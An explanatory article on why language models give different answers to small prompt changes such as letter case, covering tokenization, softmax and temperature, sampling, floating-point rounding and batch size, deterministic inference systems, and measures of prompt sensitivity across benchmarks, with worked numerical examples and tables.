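# Why small changes to a prompt, such as letter case, change a language model's answers and explanations

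## How a language model turns a prompt into an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The model receives a prompt, which is all the text that reaches it before it starts to answer, and produces its answer one small piece at a time. A small change to the prompt can change both the answer and the reason given for it, even when the meaning stays the same. For example, a person types "What is your favourite animal?" and the model names the octopus, because octopuses are clever and can solve puzzles. The person then opens a new chat and types "what is your favourite animal?" without the capital W, and the model names the dolphin, because dolphins are playful and live in close groups.

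The capital letter may have caused the difference, but typing the capitalised question twice could easily have produced the same two answers. Finding out which happened requires looking at how the model picks its words.

### From text to probabilities

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are often words or parts of words but can also be single characters or bytes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said that a token is typically about 3.5 English characters long, but this varies by tokenizer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the tokenizer of the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model receives only those numbers.

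Letter case first matters at this step. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) note in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* that changing the case of a text leaves its words the same but can give the model a different sequence of token numbers. The vocabulary may well have separate entries for "What" and "what", even though a reader sees them as one word.

The prompt usually contains more than the person typed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, lists system instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool output among the things a prompt may contain. Two people who type the same question may therefore send different prompts without knowing it.

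The model uses the prompt to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It turns the token at each position in the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Within the layers, an operation called attention lets each position take in information from the positions before it, so the list at the last position comes to reflect the whole prompt, including a capital letter at its beginning. The model then compares this final list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary and gives higher logits to tokens whose lists match it better.

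Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting outside the model that has no effect when T = 1. Since every logit appears in the sum, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of all the others.

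### From probabilities to text

A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable one. Under sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.40 comes up 40% of the time. One simple method is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, and pick the token whose segment contains a random number. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed produces the same series of numbers.

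Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and raising it makes that token less likely. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal with four tokens, the leading token has probability 0.869 at temperature 0.5, 0.637 at temperature 1 and 0.453 at temperature 2. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding. Decoders can also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

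The model then adds the chosen token to the prompt and computes new logits from the longer text. It repeats this for every token of the answer, so one different token early on can change everything after it. Once "octopus" is in the text, the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it, and the model will almost certainly give a reason for liking octopuses. Small chances of divergence also add up quickly. If two runs that have matched so far have a 90% chance of matching on each new token, they will produce the same 20-token sentence only about 12% of the time.

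### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what a small change in the prompt can do. Suppose that each animal's name is a single token and that the model can only answer octopus, dolphin or dog. These animals are realistic choices, since they were the three most common answers when Sean Harrington put the question to 22 models in *AI loves octopuses*. For the capitalised question, let the logits be 2.40 for octopus, 2.08 for dolphin and 0 for dog. Their exponentials are about 11, 8 and 1, which total 20, so the probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. Temperature 0.5 doubles each logit, which squares the exponentials to about 121, 64 and 1 and gives probabilities of about 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01.

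Now suppose that lower case raises dolphin's logit by 0.4 and leaves the other two unchanged. Dolphin's exponential rises from 8 to about 11.9, and the probabilities at temperature 1 become 0.46 for octopus, 0.50 for dolphin and 0.04 for dog. Dolphin's probability has risen by only ten percentage points, but this is enough to change the greedy decoding answer from always octopus for the capitalised question to always dolphin for the lower-case one.

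If dolphin's logit had risen by 0.3, its probability would have reached 0.47, and greedy decoding would still have produced octopus, at 0.48. Greedy decoding is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model responds to a change in the prompt. It hides any shift that leaves the most likely word the same, and it makes a small shift that reverses a near-tie look like a complete change of answer.

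Sampling has the opposite problem, because answers can differ even when the prompt stays the same. Two sampled answers to the capitalised question agree if both are octopus, both dolphin or both dog, which has a probability of 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05² = 0.465. They therefore differ 53.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for one answer to each version of the question. The table gives the same comparison at lower temperatures, calculated from unrounded values.

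| Temperature | Capitalised: octopus / dolphin / dog | Lower case: octopus / dolphin / dog | Two answers to the capitalised question differ | One answer to each version differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 / 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.46 / 0.50 / 0.04 | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 / 0.34 / 0.01 | 0.46 / 0.54 / under 0.01 | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| 0 (greedy) | always octopus | always dolphin | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 1, a single pair of answers cannot show that letter case mattered. Getting two different animals is almost no evidence, since it is only 1.02 times as likely if lower case has the supposed effect as if it has none. The exact pair in the story, octopus for the capitalised question and dolphin for the other, is slightly better evidence because the supposed effect makes it 1.25 times as likely. That would raise someone's confidence in the effect from 50% to only about 55%.

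This example assumes that letter case affects the answer, and the effect becomes visible if both versions of the question use the same random number. A draw of 0.50 then gives octopus for the capitalised question, where any draw below 0.55 gives octopus, but dolphin for the lower-case question, where only draws below 0.46 give octopus. Over all possible draws, the two answers would differ about 10% of the time, always because of letter case. If each question used its own random number, the answers would differ more than 50% of the time even without a change in letter case, which would make the 10% effect hard to see.

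The same difficulty arises with real models. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measures how much of the variation in models' output comes from the prompt, the choice of model, and sampling within one model. For the originality of the output, the prompt accounted for 36.43% of the variation and sampling for 10.56%. For the quantity of output, the prompt accounted for only 4.22% and sampling for 33.70%. Anyone comparing two prompts therefore needs repeated answers to each, because with one answer per prompt, sampling noise can look like an effect of the prompt. How serious this risk is depends heavily on what the test measures.

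### Three causes of differing answers

Two answers to what looks like the same question can differ because of sampling, numerical non-determinism or prompt sensitivity. Sampling picks tokens at random, so the same prompt and probabilities can produce different answers. Numerical non-determinism shifts the probabilities slightly even when the prompt is the same, because computers round numbers and the rounding can vary with the load on the server. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these shifts have a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes both octopus and dolphin. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the probabilities caused by a change to the prompt that preserves its meaning, such as dropping the capital W.

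Prompt sensitivity is different from non-determinism, although people often use that word for both. An algorithm is deterministic if it always produces the same output for a given input. Thinking Machines, an AI company, also uses this definition in its essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A program that checks passwords is deterministic even though it accepts "Secret" and rejects "secret". Similarly, a deterministic model can respond differently to "What" and "what" because they are different inputs. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyzes prompt sensitivity without any randomness. It treats a model as a mathematical function from a prompt to the logarithm of the next token's probability, and derives a limit on how much the function's values can differ for two prompts with the same meaning.

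Whether the other two causes, sampling and numerical non-determinism, count as non-determinism depends on what one regards as the input. Hydari and Iqbal argue that random sampling is repeatable in principle, and they supply code in which two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, start from the same seed and should sample identical text. Thinking Machines similarly argue that a server would return exactly the same results if it received exactly the same requests from all its users. But a person typing into a chat window controls neither the seed nor the other users' requests, so for that person the prompt is the whole input, and the same prompt gives different answers. In this sense both causes are non-determinism, and together they make up run-to-run variation. Prompt sensitivity is separate, because it would remain even if the same prompt always produced the same answer.

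Researchers can therefore measure these effects separately, as *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does. To measure sampling noise, the study asks a model each question in a single wording with ten different seeds. To measure prompt sensitivity, it sets the temperature to zero and asks each question in 30 wordings, which combine three tones with ten persona descriptions. The spread of the answers in each set gives the size of each effect. Setting the temperature to zero keeps sampling from affecting the measurement of prompt sensitivity, though numerical non-determinism still can. The design also has the weakness of greedy decoding, since a model that gives two answers nearly equal probability will look far more sensitive than one that gives one answer a much higher probability, even if the wording shifts their logits by the same amount.

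Outsiders cannot copy this design with some of the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, and they cannot switch the reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit the temperature, and reasoning is always on for those models. Greedy decoding is then unavailable. The model also draws a series of reasoning tokens before it answers, instead of making the single draw in the worked example, and any of those tokens can shift the answer towards the octopus or the dolphin. Researchers testing these models have to rely on repeated answers, whereas those who run a model on their own computer can still set the temperature and read every probability.

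## Why the identical prompt can get different answers

Even greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, often doesn't produce the same answer every time, because the probabilities shift slightly between runs. Most of these shifts are far too small to affect the answer, but occasionally one changes a token, which can change the rest of the answer.

### How one token redirects a whole answer

If two runs of the same prompt have a 1% chance of diverging at each new token, 87% of 200-token answers diverge somewhere. Even a much smaller chance adds up over a long answer. At 0.01% per token, only 2% of 200-token answers diverge, but 63% of 10,000-token answers do. A model that reasons before it answers can write that many tokens on a hard problem.

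In real text, the risk varies by token. It is close to zero where only one continuation makes sense, such as the second half of a word, and highest where two continuations are about equally likely.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly two answers to the same request diverge after their first differing token. They sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server handled several together. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two answers to a request usually began with hundreds of matching tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, however, most pairs had very few consecutive matching tokens. The comparison goes position by position, so one extra word can make everything after it count as different, even if the two answers make the same points.

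The consequences are larger when a model controls other software. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support system in which the model can look up accounts, issue refunds and pass cases to a person. Given the same customer message, the model may ask a question in one run, check the account in another and pass the case to a person in a third. Each action adds new information to the prompt, so the runs diverge further.

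### Why the order of addition matters

The shifts in probability begin with rounding. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that gives the scale. The result of every addition has to fit into those digits, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Thinking Machines illustrate this with two sums that ought to be equal, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

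(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first sum, the computer must store 0.1 + 1e20. At that scale, the usual 64-bit format can only represent numbers about 16,000 apart, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second sum, the two large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. Order can also change the total when the numbers are small. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers, none larger than 1, in thousands of random orders, they got 102 different totals.

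Language models often run in much coarser formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can only represent numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. Starting with 0.0016 + 1 gives a total of exactly 1, because each small number is less than half a step and is lost to rounding when added separately. The more precise 32-bit format, FP32, gives the same total in both orders.

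### From server load to a different word

A server running a language model does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which are most efficient when processing many requests at once. The server therefore groups waiting requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. Batches are larger when more people are using the server. Requests also join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size can change many times during a single answer.

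Batch size affects how the GPU divides up its sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two processing units. If the request is alone, the software gives each unit half of the sum so that neither sits idle, and gets (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, both units are already busy, so each handles whole requests and adds the numbers one after another, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals can differ in their last digits. The number and length of other users' requests can change the rounding, although their text doesn't enter the calculation.

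These differences pass through the model's layers to the logits. The highest logit usually stays the highest, unless another is very close. Yuan and colleagues show the leading candidates for one token in two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding produced a different word.

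The probabilities moved almost exactly as they would if the logit of "know" had fallen by 0.125 and the other logits had stayed the same. BF16 represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so one rounding step in a single logit may have been enough to cause the change.

A change of this size could also change the answer in the octopus example. For the lower-case question, dolphin had a logit of 2.48 and octopus 2.40, so a fall of 0.125 in dolphin's logit would put octopus first. For the capitalised question, octopus led by 0.32, so it would stay first after a change of that size. A tester using greedy decoding might then see octopus every time for the capitalised question and a mixture of octopus and dolphin for the other. A tester who collected only one answer to each question could easily miss the effect of the capital letter.

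### Parallel threads or batch size

An older explanation also starts from rounding but traces the changing order of addition to timing. A GPU runs many small tasks, called threads, at the same time. If it adds their results in the order they finish, tiny differences in timing change that order. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, attributing the order to thread scheduling.

In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines argued that this account is wrong for most language models. As an example of the account, he quoted a passage that also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. GPUs have an operation, the atomic add, that adds results in the order they arrive. But computing logits from a prompt typically does not use it, because programmers have found ways to add results in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

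He supports the argument with two short programs. The first multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and gets the same result each time, which would be unlikely if thread timing affected the sums. The second multiplies a single row by a table, then multiplies the same row again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differ by up to 1,669, in sums of 4,096 terms as large as a million. Each calculation gives the same result when repeated, so the difference comes from the batch size, not chance. A calculation is batch-invariant if it gives each request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Standard GPU software generally lacks this property.

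A private computer that handles one request at a time could still give varying answers if thread timing were the cause, but it should repeat itself exactly if batch size is. In that second case, a busy server could also repeat itself exactly if its software always added in the same order. The batch-size explanation also applies to other kinds of processor, since they too handle requests in batches. The older thread-timing explanation may still hold for particular systems, because some software uses atomic adds, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS*.

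Thinking Machines then tested the batch explanation on a full model. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero, with each answer running to 1,000 tokens. They received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When they used batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were the same.

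Eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so at least 72 came from later splits among the other 992. The first split affected fewer than 1% of the runs and therefore accounts for only a small part of the variation. It also created no contradiction, since Queens is part of New York City.

### How much answers vary in practice

The Feynman test counts different texts, but a difference usually matters only if it changes the conclusion. Yuan and colleagues tested for such changes using mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. They ran four open models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the tests in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format more precise than BF16. The table gives their results for two of the models on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems)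 and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). Each cell shows how much accuracy and answer length varied across the 12 set-ups, as a standard deviation.

| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasons first), AIME 2024 | 9.15 points; 9,190 tokens | 5.74 points; 5,990 tokens | 0 points; 0 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 points; 2,774 tokens | 1.12 points; 2,090 tokens | 0.12 points; 139 tokens |
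| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (answers directly), AIME 2024 | 1.71 points; 211 tokens | 0 points; 48 tokens | 0 points; 0 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 points; 53 tokens | 0.36 points; 15 tokens | 0 points; 0 tokens |

The 9-point figure corresponds to about three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, but its accuracy varied by only about one point because most of the divergences either left the final answer unchanged or cancelled out across the 500 problems. In FP32, only 2.2% of the answers diverged. The set-ups differ in hardware as well as batch size, so these figures reflect more than server load. They are a better guide to how results vary when another laboratory repeats a test than when one person sends the same prompt twice.

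Rounding also matters at higher temperatures, although its effect there is harder to separate from that of sampling. Yuan and colleagues repeated some tests at temperature 0.7 and averaged accuracy over many runs. For the reasoning model on AIME in BF16, the average varied across set-ups by 1.72 points with 16 runs and by 0.37 points with 64. A spread caused by chance alone would also shrink with more runs. With 64 runs in FP32, the spread was 0.74 points, larger than in BF16. Plausibly, rounding makes runs that share a seed diverge, after which they behave like separate random samples. This would change individual answers without making the model more or less accurate on average.

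*Beyond Reproducibility* gives a closer view by tracking the probabilities themselves. The study ran four open models on four types of GPU and placed each test question in a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other exam questions, 50 times for each combination. For about 90% of the candidate tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities over the 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart. About 1% had a gap of 5%. The 90% figure makes the models look steadier than they are, because most candidates had almost no probability to begin with.

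The logits varied by about the same amount whether a token was likely or unlikely. Softmax is what makes the effect uneven. If a token with probability p has its logit changed by a small amount δ, and the other logits stay the same, its probability changes by roughly

p(1 − p)δ

With δ = 0.125, the probability of a token at 50% changes by about 3 percentage points, while that of a token at 99% changes by about 0.1, so rounding rarely has much effect on a token with no serious competitor.

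The study also found similar variation in models ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). If that holds more widely, some models give the same answer more consistently than others mainly because they have fewer near-ties or write shorter answers. Yuan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The reasoning models wrote much longer answers, and their two leading candidates were often nearly tied.

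Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches and *Beyond Reproducibility* found more in larger ones, but the two studies measured different things. For each batch size, Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs, whereas the later study used one GPU and changed the other questions in the batch. Those questions differ in length, which can change how the GPU divides its sums even when the number of questions stays the same. Neither result shows that small or large batches generally make a server more repeatable.

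Commercial models can change their conclusions as well. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from United States appeals cases that judges had decided two to one. Each question summarised the facts, gave the best arguments for both sides and asked which party should win. They asked three models that were among the best in late 2024 each question 20 times, with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners across the 20 runs for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%.

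These rates are a poor guide to ordinary legal queries, because the researchers chose difficult questions and wrote them to be evenly balanced. A question also counts as unstable if just one answer in 20 differs from the rest, so a model that favours one party 95% of the time would count as unstable on 64% of questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did give the same answer almost every time on many questions.

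A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which a model had changed sides and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers simply gave the arguments different weight. Someone who read only one would have seen a competent case for that party and no sign that the next run might support the other. Difficulty alone does not explain which questions were unstable, because most of the instability was specific to individual models. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance if the models' instability were unrelated.

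Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not establish the cause because the companies do not reveal how they run their models. Besides rounding and batch size, requests may have gone to servers with different hardware. Their results also show that the temperature setting is a poor guide to repeatability. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1, changed sides on 14 of 50 questions (28%), a lower rate than GPT-4o's at temperature zero.

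### What it costs to make answers repeatable

Engineers can remove numerical non-determinism from a server, which can help with training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it generated. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model often round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In a training experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made performance collapse partway through when it was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when they made the two calculations match exactly.

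The most direct solution is a batch-invariant kernel. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A batch-invariant kernel splits up and adds each sum in the same way regardless of the batch, so it often cannot use the fastest method for that batch. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open programs for running models on servers, both offer modes that use such kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test in which SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while its deterministic mode produced one.

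At that time, SGLang's mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include many of the largest open models. Support has since widened, and in August 2026 Zhao and colleagues ran vLLM's batch-invariant mode on two such models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. More recent measurements, including those in *Detent* (2026), which proposes a faster method, show that speed is still the main obstacle.

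| Source | Batch-invariant mode | Cost compared with the normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Modified vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 answers |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 34% slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when processing large sets of requests |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM | 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4 for one decoding step; up to 74% lower throughput |
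| *Detent* | SGLang | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token |
| *Detent* | vLLM | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long per token |

The figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they do not show that the modes have become slower. The slowdown varies too much to describe with a single percentage. LMSYS recommended its mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

Another option is to use a higher-precision format, FP32, which makes rounding errors so small that they seldom change a token but takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged in their test. Higher precision only makes near-ties less likely to flip, unlike a fixed order of addition, which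 prevents flips entirely on a given system.

Newer methods are designed to keep the fast kernels. Zhao and colleagues observe that most standard kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch's overall shape stays the same. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, such as 256. This cut the decoding step in the table from 88.4 to 32.6 milliseconds. CoRun suits busy servers best, because a server with one active request would do most of its computation on dummy entries. *Detent* does not change the batch, but fixes the values the software uses to choose a kernel, so the batch's size no longer affects the choice.

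LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, relies on most tokens coming out the same anyway. It generates a few dozen tokens in the normal way, then recomputes them together in a pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one and generates the rest again, so the user sees only checked tokens.

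LLM-42 does extra work only for requests that need a repeatable answer. In one test, 11 requests shared a server and one of them needed a repeatable answer. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. With LLM-42, it fell only to 911. MarginGate, a related method that Zhao and colleagues describe, saves further work by checking a token only when the leading candidates are close enough for rounding to reverse their order.

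Even a deterministic server such as CoRun guarantees the same answer only while the model, hardware, software, numerical format and division of work among GPUs stay the same. After a provider updates its software, a repeated prompt may get a different answer, even at temperature zero and with the same seed.

Customers of commercial services have less control than people who run their own server. They cannot set the temperature on some leading reasoning models, and where a service accepts a seed, it offers only partial control. Joshi and colleagues point out that in its 2024 documentation, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output for requests with the same seed. OpenAI also supplied a code, the system fingerprint, to help developers notice changes to its systems. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a seed usually cannot control the batch, the hardware or the model version on someone else's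 server.

### The case against forced determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that identical answers are the wrong goal, because a language model is a probability distribution over possible answers and a system that always returns one of them hides the rest. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means every run produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means the possible answers keep the same frequencies, even if individual runs differ. Semantic stability means the meaning, or the result of the task, stays the same, though the wording may change. They would prioritize the last two.

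Experiments support this. Testing a model on one deterministic answer per prompt gave misleading results. Models that looked reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the researchers reworded it or added noise. Some abilities that clearly emerged as models grew larger under sampling did not appear under greedy decoding. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and combine their answers also became less accurate when every line had to be the same.

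Their fourth concern is safety. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time, greedy decoding may never produce it, and a single sampled answer will miss it 99% of the time. A tester who samples 300 answers has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Determinism can also help an attacker, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will do so every time.

These are good reasons to collect many answers, but they are stronger arguments against greedy decoding and single-answer tests than against repeatable arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues separate deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than rounding errors. Batch-invariant software can provide that kind of variation. SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, lets the user choose a seed for each request. It uses the seed to compute a random-looking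 number for each candidate token, adds that number to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. This is mathematically equivalent to ordinary sampling, but the same prompt and seed always give the same answer.

On such a system, a tester could give a real model both versions of the octopus question with the same random numbers, as in the worked example, and later reproduce any answer exactly.

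## How much answers change when only the formatting changes

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by giving a model several versions of each question in a benchmark (a standard set of questions with known answers), all asking for the same thing. Their results range from almost no change in accuracy to swings of more than 70 percentage points. The models differ, and researchers also disagree about which edits keep the meaning, how to score an answer and whether to allow for run-to-run variation.

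### What counts as the same question

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines a change to a prompt as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the change removes no information needed to find it. This definition allows typos and changes of tone. It does not depend on what happens inside the model, where a misspelled word may become a very different sequence of tokens.

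Some typos ruin a question, so Romanou and colleagues checked the four types of edit most likely to cause damage: typos, split words, merged words and deleted stopwords (common words such as "of" and "to"). Three experts read 35 edited questions for every combination of edit and benchmark. The researchers also used GPT-5 to check a larger sample of 2,400, and it flagged only five as having lost something essential. These failures occurred where an edit affected a word or symbol that the question's logic depended on, such as "greater than" or a mathematical sign.

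Another approach allows only edits that are very unlikely to change the meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar, or set of rules, for laying out a prompt with labels such as "Passage" and "Answer". The rules allow changes to the punctuation after a label, the spacing between parts, the letter case of the labels and the numbering of a list, but not to the words of a label or the text that follows it.

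Replacing words is riskier. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to replace words in benchmark questions with synonyms, then tested 23 models at temperature zero. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, while changes to sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. But in one question, the synonyms also removed a clue that a student would have used. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the edit changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities".

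Damaged questions could explain much of that 7.72-point drop. All 18 models that scored above 60% on the original exam lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, as one would expect if the same questions had become harder for every model. Romanou and colleagues also tested paraphrases that used different vocabulary and that people rated highly. Llama 3.3 70B lost an average of only 0.83 points on these across six benchmarks, compared with 9.3 points on MMLU in the test by Kostić and colleagues. The benchmarks differ, but the quality of the paraphrases probably matters too.

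*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition. It describes five kinds of prompt rewrite as semantically equivalent, including one that adds vague terms such as "roughly". But a request for roughly 500 words differs in meaning from a request for 500 words, and a good model should treat them differently.

A faulty template can also make a model look sensitive to prompt changes when it isn't. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) studies judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, included a template that reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that understood the templates perfectly would have appeared to contradict itself. The current version uses templates such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", which call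 for the same yes or no answer.

### How researchers measure sensitivity

The table shows invented results for three questions in four formats, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Times correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% | |

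The simplest measure is the spread, which is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst. Here the spread is 33 percentage points.

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptSensiScore, which measures how often two formats give different results on the same question. Four formats make six pairs. On question B, one format is right and the other wrong in four of the six pairs, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Results on questions A and C are the same in every format, so both score 0 and the average is 0.22. Two formats picked at random therefore give different results on 22% of the questions, on average. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as robust if its score is below 0.1.

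Romanou and colleagues instead split the variance of the results, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Six of the twelve results are 1 and six are 0, so the mean is 0.5. Every result is 0.5 from the mean, so the total variance is 0.5², or 0.25.

Some of this variance exists because the model finds certain questions harder than others. The average results for questions A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the variance of those three averages is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.167. The rest comes from changes within a question. Questions A and C have no variance across formats, while question B has 0.25, so the average is (0 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.083. The two parts add up to the total:

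0.25 = 0.167 (items) + 0.083 (prompts)

Brittleness is the share of the total variance that comes from the prompts, here 0.083 / 0.25, or one third. For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the variance from the prompts on each benchmark and divide by the sum of the total variances.

These measures can disagree sharply. The next table shows what happens if only the results for question C change.

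| Question C | Spread | PromptSensiScore | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, as above | 33 points | 0.22 | 33% |
| Correct only in formats 3 and 4 | 0 points | 0.44 | 75% |
| Always correct | 33 points | 0.22 | 60% |

In the second row, the results on questions B and C change in opposite directions, so every format scores 67% and the spread is zero, even though two of the three results depend on the format. In the third row, the format affects only question B, as in the first row, but brittleness almost doubles because the questions differ less in difficulty. A model can therefore have a high brittleness score because most of the benchmark is easy for it, even if its answers don't change more often.

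Some studies count only changes from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 school mathematics problems with versions that have different names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". It counts a flip only when the model answers the original correctly and the edited version incorrectly.

When calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong, all of these measures miss a change from one wrong answer to another. They also don't cover questions with no correct answer, such as the one about a favourite animal. A model could switch from octopus to dolphin whenever the format changed without affecting its benchmark scores.

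### The 76-point spread

The best-known figures come from an early study by Sclar and colleagues, who tested six models on 53 tasks with a fixed set of answers to choose from. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or more worked examples and the item to answer. They drew ten layouts per task from their grammar and found a median spread of 7.5 points. The largest spread they highlight is 76 points, for Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

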